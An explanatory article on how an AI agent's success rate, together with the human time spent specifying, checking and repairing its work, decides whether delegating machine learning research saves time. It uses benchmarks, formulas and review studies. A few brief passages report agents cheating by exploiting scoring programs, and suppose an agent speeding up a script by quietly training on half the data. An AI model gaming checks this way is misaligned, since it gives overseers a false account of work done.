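# How reliable must AI agents be before delegating machine learning research to them saves time?

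## What does it mean to delegate machine learning research to an agent?

Machine learning researchers build and improve AI systems, mostly by experiment. Someone has an idea (a different training method, say, or a guess about why a model misbehaves), writes code to test it, runs the code on expensive chips, looks at the results and decides what to try next. AI agents now do a growing share of this work. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line and a code editor, that works through many steps of a task by itself. Delegation means giving an agent a whole task and getting back a finished result, rather than working through it with the agent.

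Delegating research to an agent does not necessarily save the researcher time. The researcher spends almost no time on the task while the agent is working. But someone has to describe the task, check the result and fix it if it is wrong, and an agent that fails often enough can leave its user with more work than before.

### The tasks

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and rank them. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, which for a large training run means spreading the work over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results and use them to develop new ideas. Agents have made large gains in writing code, and most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring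 rule) test software engineering. There is much less data on how well agents choose ideas or manage a large training run, so published success rates mostly cover the parts of research that are easiest to write down as a task.

RE-Bench is a benchmark built for this kind of work. It comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and it contains seven tasks, each meant to take a human expert about eight hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, list them with their scoring rules:

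| Task | What the agent must do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its behaviour | Time the script needs to train on 1,000 data points |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a custom graphics-chip program that computes running totals of a function | Time needed for 100 billion random inputs |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with a scrambled embedding layer (the table that turns pieces of text into numbers) | How well the model predicts web text |
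| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best balance of model size and training length for a large run, using only much smaller runs | Quality of the predicted settings, plus the error in the forecast |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-predicting model without division or exponentiation | How well the model predicts web text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a chatbot | How often another model prefers its answers to those of two rivals |
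| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and supporting code that get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

Other suites test related work. MLE-bench, one of the suites compared in *TREX* (2026), takes 75 tasks from Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions with human leaderboards. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) has 19 tasks, and in each the agent tries to reproduce a known improvement to the training speed of a small language model, with hints ranging from none to a short paper. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), agents get eight GPUs and an untuned nine-billion-parameter model, and try to make it better at jobs such as fixing software bugs or competition mathematics. A separate grader then scores the result on a hidden test. METR (2026) expanded its own broader collection, which includes RE-Bench, to 228 tasks, 31 of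 which would take a person eight hours or more.

In all of these, the instructions are complete and a program can grade the result. Real research tasks often have neither property, which affects how much we should trust the numbers.

### One delegation from start to finish

In Optimize LLM Foundry, for example, a researcher has a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data), but the script is too slow. Speeding it up by hand would take about a working day.

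The researcher begins by telling the agent which files matter, what hardware is available, and that the trained model must come out the same as before. The last condition is easy to forget because it is so obvious to a person. If the researcher leaves it out, the agent could make the script faster by training on half the data and still satisfy the instructions.

The researcher can then do something else while the agent works. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) includes excerpts from an agent's attempt at this task. The agent read the script and its configuration file, then increased the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each update). A built-in test compared the model's final weights with those from the original script, and the difference was too large. The agent undid a change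 to the learning rate and tried again. After more trial and error, it reached a valid solution.

The researcher next has to check the work. RE-Bench supplies the test on the weights, so checking took almost no effort here, and the agent could run the test as it worked. In an ordinary project, the researcher might have to write that test, or read through the edits and reason about them. Without the test, the agent's early attempts could have looked successful, because the script ran, perhaps faster, even though it trained a slightly different model.

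After checking the result, the researcher accepts it, sends the agent back for another try, or does the task by hand. How easy that choice is depends on how the agent failed. On Fix Embedding, the same Amazon model tried to copy weights between two models of different sizes and got an error message, which anyone would notice. On Restricted Architecture MLM, it built and compared a series of plausible designs but overlooked the training step that a valid submission needs. A researcher who skimmed that work might well be impressed. If a researcher misses a failure and uses the result in later work, it becomes an undetected error and causes problems there.

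For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and found seven stages of supervision: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things manually, and updating assets (turning recurring guidance into something reusable). The stages loop back into one another. Treating delegation as a handover followed by a single check is therefore a simplification, though a useful one, since every stage except waiting takes human time that should be counted somewhere.

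### Counting the human time

Delegating a task still takes human time, measured here as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand. The specification time, *s*, is the fraction spent describing the task to the agent, and the checking time, *c*, is the fraction spent deciding whether the result is right. If the eight-hour task above takes half an hour to describe and an hour to check, then *s* is 0.5/8, or about 0.06, and *c* is 1/8, or about 0.13.

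They are fractions because an hour of checking is cheap for a day's work and pointless for an hour's. Kwa and colleagues have a small example from METR's own code. The people who maintain that code needed 3.5 minutes on average to grade an agent's fix, while making the fixes themselves took them anywhere from 5 minutes to almost 4 hours. At the average grading time, *c* would be 0.7 for a five-minute fix and under 0.2 for a twenty-minute one. (Easy fixes were generally quicker to grade, so the true gap is probably smaller.)

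Developers seem to judge informally whether delegating a task will save time. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59 percent said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38 percent when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. And 51 percent kept tasks they wanted to understand deeply or practise on. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, includes 67 answers about what made them lose time. Wrong or low-quality output came up in 49 percent of these, more often than prompting and steering (21 percent) or verification (18 percent), which take time even when the agent succeeds.

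The balance may shift as agents improve. Kwa (2026) ran a two-hour exercise in which three METR researchers simulated two days of work with agents far stronger than those available at the time. One reported spending the simulated days writing down goals and giving feedback on drafts. Kwa observed that on tasks near the limit of what the agents could do, people spent all their time checking. A referee decided how well the agents did, so the exercise is mainly evidence of what experienced users expect.

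Speedup is the human time the work takes without the agent, divided by the human time it takes with the agent. If the agent gets the eight-hour task right at the first attempt, the researcher spends an hour and a half, and the speedup is 8/1.5, or about 5.3. If the result is wrong and the researcher redoes the task by hand, the total is nine and a half hours and the speedup is 8/9.5, or about 0.84, so delegating loses time.

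Losses like that occur in practice. In an update on its productivity experiments, METR (2026) restated its finding that using AI in early 2025 made developers' tasks take 19 percent longer, which is also a speedup of 0.84. METR thought developers were probably benefiting more from the tools by early 2026, but the newer data were weak, partly because it is hard to tell how long a task took someone who was running several agents at once.

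A speedup on delegated tasks also differs from a speedup on the whole job. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) estimated the speedup for seven of its technical staff from records of their work with a coding agent. It used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken by hand, and counted the human time as the number of ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. The ratio of the first to the second ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people delegate tasks they expect to go well, including some they would not have done by hand. The overall gain is also smaller when only part of the day is sped up. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done.

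### Where a success rate comes from

The success rate, *p*, is the share of an agent's attempts at a kind of task that produce a result good enough to use. A researcher seldom knows *p* for the task at hand. Published success rates come from benchmarks and depend on what each benchmark counts as a pass.

Researchers usually fix a set of tasks, run the agent on each one several times from the same starting point, and score every run with a program. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs for each agent and task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists six as the current number. Scores on a scale are then converted to a pass or a fail. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of human experts who worked on the task for seven to nine hours, so an agent that falls just short of it gets a zero, as does one whose code crashes. METR also searches the runs for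 cheating, in which the agent exploits the scoring program instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide the suspicious cases.

Each task is repeated because the same agent can approach it differently each time and get a different result. Averaging the repeats gives a pass rate for each task, and averaging those rates gives the headline figure. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), too many papers report a pass rate from a single run.

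Pass rates on RE-Bench have climbed quickly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's run logs, lists GPT-5 (August 2025) at 38 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at 62 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at 97 percent. Stronger models have come out since, and the suite can measure little further improvement. The 97 percent is not the chance that an agent will succeed on a given researcher's next task, which may be vaguer or require months of knowledge about the project. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that running more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

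### Two ways to score 50 percent

Suppose an agent attempts each of a benchmark's ten tasks six times, and 30 of the 60 runs pass. The agent could have an even chance of passing each task, or it could always pass five tasks and always fail the other five, and its overall pass rate would be 50 percent in both cases.

Milletarì and Kundu give a less extreme case. An agent succeeds 20 percent of the time on one task and 80 percent of the time on another, and the easier task comes up a quarter of the time. The agent's average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35 percent, which is not its success rate on either task.

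Two agents that each succeed half the time can be very different to delegate to. If one has a 50 percent chance of success on every attempt at any task, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one good result to 75 percent, and a third raises it to 87.5 percent. But its past successes don't help predict whether the next attempt will work, so the researcher has to check every result. If the other always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, retrying is a waste of time, but a researcher who learns which tasks it can do can delegate those and do the others themselves.

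Actual agents fall in the middle, as METR has also found on its own tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running the model Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time.

Success also depends heavily on how long a task is. METR summarizes this with a time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

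In the eight-hour example, a good result gave a speedup of 5.3 and a bad one gave 0.84. When a researcher delegates many such tasks, the success rate determines the proportion of good and bad results, and therefore how much time delegation saves.

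## Why can 50 percent success save little time and 90 percent a lot?

A researcher whose agent succeeds half the time has to describe and check all of the delegated work and still do half of it by hand. If the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, the researcher has to do only a tenth by hand.

### Ten tasks

Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would each take eight hours by hand, or 80 hours in all. Describing a task to the agent takes 24 minutes, which makes *s* 0.05. There is no ready-made test this time, so the researcher checks every result by reading the agent's edits and rerunning parts of the work. That takes two hours per task, which makes *c* 0.25. The researcher never misjudges a result and redoes failed tasks from scratch.

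Describing the ten tasks takes 4 hours and checking them takes 20. If the agent gets five right, the researcher spends 40 hours doing the other five. The total is 64 hours instead of 80, a speedup of 1.25. If the agent gets nine right, the researcher spends only 8 hours doing the remaining one, and the total is 32 hours, a speedup of 2.5.

Counting the time one task takes by hand as 1, the general formula is:

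expected human time = *s* + *c* + (1 − *p*)

The researcher spends times *s* and *c* on every task, and on a fraction 1 − *p* of tasks also spends the full time needed to do the work by hand. The speedup is 1 divided by the average total time per task, *s* + *c* + (1 − *p*).

| Success rate | Human time for ten tasks | Time saved | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 104 hours | −30% | 0.77 |
| 30% | 80 hours | 0% | 1.0 |
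| 50% | 64 hours | 20% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 40 hours | 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 32 hours | 60% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 24.8 hours | 69% | 3.2 |
| 100% | 24 hours | 70% | 3.3 |

The break-even success rate, at which the total equals 1, is *p* = *s* + *c*, or 30 percent here. Each success saves one task's worth of work, and describing and checking take 0.3 of a task every time, so the agent has to succeed three times in ten to save as much time as describing and checking take.

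*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same formula to OpenAI's benchmark of real professional tasks, which mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and slides rather than machine learning research. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, so *c* was about 0.27. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to a human expert's 12.5 percent of the time, which is below break-even and gave an estimated speedup of 0.87. The estimated speedup was 1.02 for o4-mini, whose work was preferred 29.1 percent of the time, and 1.12 for GPT-5, at 39 percent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would score higher. The estimate has no term for *s* because the benchmark supplies the instructions. If writing them took 5 percent of the task time, o4-mini's speedup would fall to about 0.97, and using it would lose time.

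Averaging speedups across tasks can overstate the time saved. In the ten-task example, a success has a speedup of 3.3 and a failure 0.77. These average about 2, but the true speedup at 50 percent success is 1.25, because a failed task takes the researcher 10.4 hours and a successful one 2.4, so failures take up most of the time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends dividing average times instead of averaging ratios, since managers usually want to know how the total hours changed.

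### Why the curve steepens

Each extra percentage point of success saves about five minutes on an eight-hour task, whether success rises from 50 to 51 percent or from 90 to 91. But the total time is much smaller at 90 percent, so saving five minutes raises the speedup more. The slope of the speedup curve equals the square of the speedup. That slope is about 1.6 at 50 percent success and 6.25 at 90 percent, so an extra percentage point adds four times as much to the speedup at 90 percent.

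The choice between measuring hours saved and measuring speedup depends on what the researcher does with the free time. A researcher who has only these ten tasks saves 16 hours at 50 percent success and 48 hours, three times as many, at 90 percent. If the same researcher has a long backlog of similar tasks and works 40 hours a week, they finish five tasks a week by hand, 6.25 with the weaker agent and 12.5 with the stronger one, so the stronger agent adds six times as many tasks as the weaker one. A research group with many untested ideas is probably closer to the second case, if the later ideas are worth about as much as the earlier ones.

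At 100 percent success, the speedup reaches its maximum of 1/(*s* + *c*), or 3.3. An agent that cuts its failure rate from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the speedup from 2.5 to 3.2. A further cut to 0.1 percent adds almost nothing, because the researcher already spends nearly all the time describing tasks and checking outputs. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) starts from the same observation, that experts who must review every output still spend time on every task.

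Lijo calculates this ceiling for GPT-5 on GDPval. The model takes about 4.5 minutes per task, 90 times faster than an expert. Reviewing its draft takes another 109 minutes, so the overall speedup can't exceed 3.6 times, even if every draft is perfect. This ceiling assumes that people keep checking just as carefully, but they may check less as they come to trust an agent.

Having to redo failures by hand also limits the speedup. Under this model, even if describing tasks and checking results took no time, the speedup couldn't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2 at 50 percent success, 5 at 80 percent and 10 at 90 percent.

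The time spent describing the task and checking the result also determines how much larger the speedup is at 90 percent success than at 50 percent. If describing and checking took no time, the speedup would be five times as large. It is twice as large when *s* + *c* is 0.3, and only 1.6 times as large when *s* + *c* is 0.55. A fivefold speedup requires *s* + *c* + (1 − *p*) to be no more than 0.2, so an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time can deliver it only if describing and checking together take no more than a tenth as long as doing the task by hand.

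When an agent passes break-even, people may suddenly use it much more, even though the time it saves changes little. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate and check, or delegate without checking. It is nearly always best for the worker to delegate every time or not at all, so a tiny change in the AI's ability, or in the worker's ability to spot errors, can reverse the choice. In the ten-task example, break-even is at 30 percent success. A researcher whose agent improves from 29 to 31 percent should switch from delegating nothing to delegating everything, but will save only five minutes per task. A sudden rise in the use of agents is therefore weak evidence of a sudden rise in productivity.

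### Changing the assumptions

The worked example uses one value for checking and assumes that a person redoes the whole task after every failure. A more general version replaces (1 − *p*) with (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *f* is the human time that a failure adds, again as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand. In the worked example, *f* equals 1.

| Assumption | Speedup at 50% | At 80% | At 90% | At 99% | Break-even |
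|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (*c* = 0.25, *f* = 1) | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 30% |
| Checking takes half as long as the task (*c* = 0.5) | 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 55% |
| Checking is very cheap (*c* = 0.05) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 10% |
| Failures also take time to diagnose (*f* = 1.2) | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 42% |
| Failures are quicker to repair than redo (*f* = 0.4) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 | None |

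Slower checking reduces the time saved at every success rate. If a check takes half as long as the task, an agent that succeeds 50 percent of the time wastes time, and even a 99 percent agent less than doubles the researcher's speed. An 80 percent agent whose work is very quick to check saves more time than a 99 percent agent whose work takes as long to check as in the worked example.

Time spent diagnosing failures matters mainly for unreliable agents. A researcher may see that a result is wrong without knowing whether the fault lies in the code, the data or the original idea. If finding the fault takes another 1.6 hours before the researcher starts again, the speedup at 50 percent success drops to 1.1, while at 99 percent it hardly changes.

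Partly useful failures have the opposite effect and weaken the case for very high reliability. Suppose the agent's training script is sound apart from one wrong setting, and fixing it takes 40 percent as long as writing the script. The speedup at 50 percent success is then 2.0, the same as for an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time but whose failures are worthless. Delegating saves time at any success rate, because even when the agent fails, describing the task, checking the result and repairing it take 70 percent as long as doing the task yourself.

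It is hard to tell from published success rates which of these cases applies. Lijo recalculated the GPT-5 figure for GDPval with repairs taking anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, and got speedups between 1.12 and 3.56. The speedup also depends on what counts as a success. When GPT-5's work lost to the expert's, Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate how bad it was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29 percent of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only that share of the losing work needed redoing, GPT-5's success rate would be around 82 percent instead of 39, and the same formula would give a speedup of about 2.2.

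Each failure may also take more human time to fix as failures get rarer. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa warned that an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and that each intervention will take more labour. Suppose that in the worked example the success rate rises from 80 to 90 percent, but each failure takes twice as much human time. The total human time is 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5 before the change and 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 after it, so the speedup stays at 2.0. This case is extreme, but it shows why a higher success rate alone doesn't guarantee a larger speedup.

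Assuming that the researcher never misjudges a result is also generous. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker catches only some of the AI's errors and redoes only those, which makes careless checking look efficient. If the researcher with the 50 percent agent notices four failures in five, the human time falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and the speedup seems to rise from 1.25 to 1.43. But one result in ten is now an undetected error, and the formula leaves out what happens when the researcher builds on it.

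A person may not need to check everything, either. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of hospital records and looked for the rule that reached a target accuracy with the least human review. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent, a person had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's results but 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's errors were easier to pick out. Two agents with nearly the same *p* can therefore require quite different amounts of human time.

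### The work that nobody delegates

These speedups apply only to delegated tasks. The rest of the job takes as long as it did before, and Amdahl's law gives the combined effect:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *d*) + *d*/*S*)

Here *d* is the share of working time that the delegated tasks would take by hand, and *S* is the speedup on those tasks. The law is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) for improving single processors, since adding more of them does not speed up the parts of a program that must run one after another.

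Using the figures from the worked example, a researcher with 100 hours of work delegates 60 of them. At 50 percent success, those 60 hours shrink to 48. The other 40 hours don't change, so the total is 88 hours and the overall speedup is 1.14. At 80 percent the overall speedup is 1.43, at 90 percent 1.56, and at 99 percent 1.71. Moving from 50 to 90 percent doubles the speedup on the delegated tasks but raises the overall speedup by less than 40 percent. Even if the delegated work took no human time, the other 40 hours would limit the overall speedup to 2.5.

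Delegation saves even less time when the delegated share of the work is small. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design in which an AI system writes designs 20 times faster than before. If writing them took a fifth of the total time, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster.

The delegated share of the work has to be calculated from the time tasks took before the agent arrived. In METR's example, a fourfold speedup for half the day gives an overall speedup of 2.5, where "half" means half of the new working day. In an eight-hour day, the four hours with the agent cover work that used to take 16, so the delegated tasks make up 16 of the 20 hours the work would take by hand, or 80 percent. If they had made up half of the old day, the overall speedup would be 1.6.

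It is uncertain how large the delegated share could become. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Amdahl's law to knowledge work in general. If a fifth of the work has to stay human, the largest possible gain is fivefold, and if a tenth has to, it is tenfold. According to the essay, the available studies record how people spend their time now, and nobody has measured the minimum human time that the work requires.

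The share of work delegated also depends on the success rate, since a sensible researcher delegates only tasks on which the agent's success rate is above break-even. Suppose better agents let someone move from delegating 30 percent of the work at 50 percent success to delegating 80 percent at 90 percent success. The overall speedup would rise from 1.06 to 1.92, compared with a rise from 1.14 to 1.56 when the share stays fixed. These shares are invented, but the share delegated would clearly rise with the success rate.

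A version of Amdahl's law also applies within each task. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) divides human effort into describing the work, checking it, correcting it and splitting it into pieces an agent can handle. Some decisions in a task are new enough that the agent can't guess what the person wants, so the person has to supply them. If describing a new decision takes as long as making it, and 30 percent of decisions are new, the speedup can't exceed 3.3 times even with a perfect agent. In Liang's simulations with the same agent, human effort per decision rose from 0.38 to 1.99 units when the share of new decisions rose from 10 to 80 percent.

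Liang's model explicitly assumes that all four kinds of effort grow in proportion to the task, so a task that is twice as long takes twice as much describing and checking. If so, *s* and *c* stay about the same as agents take on longer tasks. But a good set of automatic tests might check a large program as quickly as a small one, and a single high-level instruction can settle many smaller decisions. In those cases, *s* and *c* would fall on longer tasks.

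### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster. In practice, when one kind of work becomes faster, people do more of it. METR (2026) gives the example of a worker who writes documents and code changes. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five; with AI, each takes one hour. If the worker used to split the day evenly between the two, Amdahl's law gives a gain of 67 percent on the old mix of work. Valuing the new mix by how long it would once have taken gives a gain of 200 percent. Under METR's assumptions, the value of the worker's output rises by 124 percent.

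Kwa (2026) applied standard economic formulas to the same problem, using them to analyse researchers' output. If coding is half of a researcher's job and extra code is useless without extra thinking to match, better coding can at most double total output, as in Amdahl's law. If extra code has some value by itself, researchers can gain more by shifting their time towards coding.

For the researcher who delegates 60 percent of the work, Kwa's formulas all give an overall speedup of about 1.14 or 1.15 at 50 percent success. At 90 percent, they give 1.56 with a strict bottleneck, 1.73 in the middle case (which economists call Cobb-Douglas) and 1.9 if delegated and undelegated work can replace each other fairly well. Not knowing what people would do with the extra time therefore adds little uncertainty to the estimated speedup at 50 percent success, but considerable uncertainty at 90 percent.

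### The uplift equation

Kwa's January note for METR is partly a list of things that time horizons do not measure. One of the warnings is that an agent with a 50% horizon of some number of hours can't necessarily take over tasks shorter than that. To get from a horizon to a speedup, Kwa writes, one would need to put several measured times into "the uplift equation". That equation is nearly the same as the redo-by-hand model:

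speedup = time by hand / (prompting time + generation time + checking time + failure rate × time by hand)

Dividing each term by the time the task takes by hand turns prompting into *s*, checking into *c* and the last term into 1 − *p*. The remaining term is generation time, the time the agent takes to produce its answer, which counts if the researcher waits for it. In the worked example, 48 minutes of waiting per task would cut the speedup at 90 percent success from 2.5 to 2.0, and an agent only three times as fast as a person could never give a speedup above 3. A researcher who does something else in the meantime can leave this term out, so human time is the better measure for long machine learning experiments.

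The equation has two other forms, for work in which a person does not check every result. In one, the agent is reliable enough that the researcher accepts some extra bugs, and the expected time lost to those bugs replaces checking time. In the other, tests or other AI systems check the results with little effort, and bugs get through only when the agent cheats. In both forms, a single bug can take up far more time than the task it came from, because it can damage other projects.

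Kwa claims that some tasks, where reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect, need a success rate of 98 percent or more. This, too, requires failures that waste a lot of time, unless describing and checking together take almost as long as the task. Only then does the break-even success rate, *s* + *c*, reach 98 percent when every failure is detected and only means redoing the task. With the figures from the worked example, a 98 percent break-even means that each failure wastes 35 times as long as the task takes. For an eight-hour task that is 280 hours, or seven working weeks, which a team could lose by unknowingly building on a wrong result.

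Some of the results so far hold however long describing and checking take. If researchers redo failures by hand, a 50 percent agent can't more than double their speed on delegated tasks. If they check everything, the time spent describing and checking limits the speedup no matter how often the agent succeeds. But the speedups of 1.25 and 2.5 in the worked example depend on a checking time of 0.25 and on failures being worthless. With other plausible values, a 50 percent agent ranges from slightly slower than working by hand to about twice as fast.

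A time horizon gives only *p*, and only for tasks like those in the benchmark. Kwa suggests also measuring the time a person spends prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code manually. Researchers would have to measure these times while people do tasks of a known length with an agent of a known horizon, because the times may change with both. Kwa adds that this needs much richer data than benchmark scores, such as logs from coding tools or recordings of people's screens.

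## What does it cost to check an agent's work and repair its failures?

The ten-task example assumed that checking takes a quarter as long as the task, and that every failure means starting again by hand. Researchers have measured how long checking and repair take, though mostly for software and office work. By their figures, checking takes very roughly a tenth to a quarter of the time the task takes by hand, and repair takes a third to a half. A missed failure causes problems later, which are much harder to measure.

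### Code that passes its tests

Running automatic tests is the easiest way to check code, so it matters how often code that passes them is good enough to use. In August 2025, METR studied this using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, tried the tasks without seeing the tests that the developers had written for their own solutions. Its code passed all of those tests in 38 percent of runs.

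METR then read the code from one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that the project could not accept any of the attempts without changes, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
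| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests measured fairly well whether the code worked, but they measured hardly anything else. The other problems were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring an agent's attempt up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original developers took about 78 minutes per task, so repair would take about half as long as doing the task by hand, or a third as long after a pass. None of the agent's attempts met the project's standards, but delegating would still have saved time on average if describing the task and checking the result took less than the remaining 36 minutes.

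These estimates are rough because METR's reviewers had the human solution to compare against, which a real user wouldn't have, and were not the projects' own developers. Both projects also have very strict standards. A researcher writing a script for a single experiment may not care about its documentation, so the test result is probably the better guide for that kind of work. But one of the four passing attempts had a fault in its main function, which would matter in any experiment.

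### What maintainers would accept

METR (2026) later asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 code changes by five AI models without telling them which changes came from AI. The maintainers worked on three open-source projects, and the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

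That figure accounts for disagreement among maintainers. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent. METR treated 68 percent as the best possible score and scaled the models' results to match. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below their test scores before scaling and 24 points below after.

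If reviewers accept only 68 percent of good human work, an agent whose work was just as good would appear to fail about a third of the time. Those failures would take little work to repair, though. On average, the maintainers judged the human changes to be about 90 percent of the way to something they would accept.

Repair time depends partly on why the work was rejected. Maintainers turned down some changes for poor style and others because the code broke something else or did not solve the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of work that passed review barely rose, but many of the failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. A developer can usually fix style faster than logic, so the newer model may have saved its users more time than the change in its success rate suggests.

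METR also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon by both standards. It was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The exact ratio is uncertain because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large gap its firmest result from that analysis.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim the agents were incapable of meeting the standard, and it thinks better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison was Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models are far stronger.

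Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that many benchmark tests come from the original developer's change, so they can reject a different solution that also works. METR checked for this on 27 problems and found one case. On this benchmark, at least, tests were much more likely to pass code that maintainers would reject than to fail code they would accept.

### Reviewing and trying again

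GPT-5 is 90 times faster than a human expert on the professional tasks in GDPval, but its estimated speedup falls to 1.12 times when the expert's review time is included. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the speedup if the expert asks for another attempt after each failure.

| Model | Work preferred to the expert's | Speed of the model alone | One try, then redo by hand | Retry until the work is good |
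|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

The single-try figures come from the redo-by-hand formula. Retrying replaces the work by hand with more rounds of generation and review. An agent that succeeds a fraction *p* of the time needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected time is:

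(model time + review time) / *p*

Nearly all of this is review. Each retry adds one review, which takes a fraction *c* of the time needed to do the task by hand, and has a probability *p* of making that manual work unnecessary. If the agent needs no new instructions, retrying therefore saves time over doing the task by hand when *p* is greater than *c*. In GDPval, *c* is about 0.27. GPT-5's *p* is well above that, so retries save time. o4-mini's is just above it, so they save almost none. GPT-4o's is below it, and an expert who kept retrying would take more than twice as long as one who never used the model.

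The retry figures assume that all tasks are equally hard for the model. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded 68 percent of the time on half of the tasks and 10 percent of the time on the rest. Its average would still be 39 percent, but the hard tasks would need ten attempts each on average, and the speedup from retrying until the work is good would drop from 1.39 to about 0.6. In practice, an expert would give up on those tasks much sooner. Patwardhan and colleagues also mention that people improve their instructions after seeing a failure and review later attempts faster, both of which would raise the speedup.

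GDPval's review time of 109 minutes may be too high for ordinary use. It is the average for graders who were seeing a task for the first time and had not written it. The calculation also leaves out the time that offices already spend reviewing human work. Even with reviews this long, though, two experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed only 71 percent of the time.

Programmers who work alongside an AI tool seem to spend less time on review. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recorded developers' screens during the trial in which AI made tasks take 19 percent longer. The developers accepted less than 44 percent of what the tools generated and spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Given the slowdown, that is about 11 percent of the time the tasks would have taken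 without AI. In the 2026 follow-up, METR estimated that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for returning developers and 4 percent less for new ones. However, both results are consistent with no effect, and developers withheld tasks from the study that they didn't want to do without AI.

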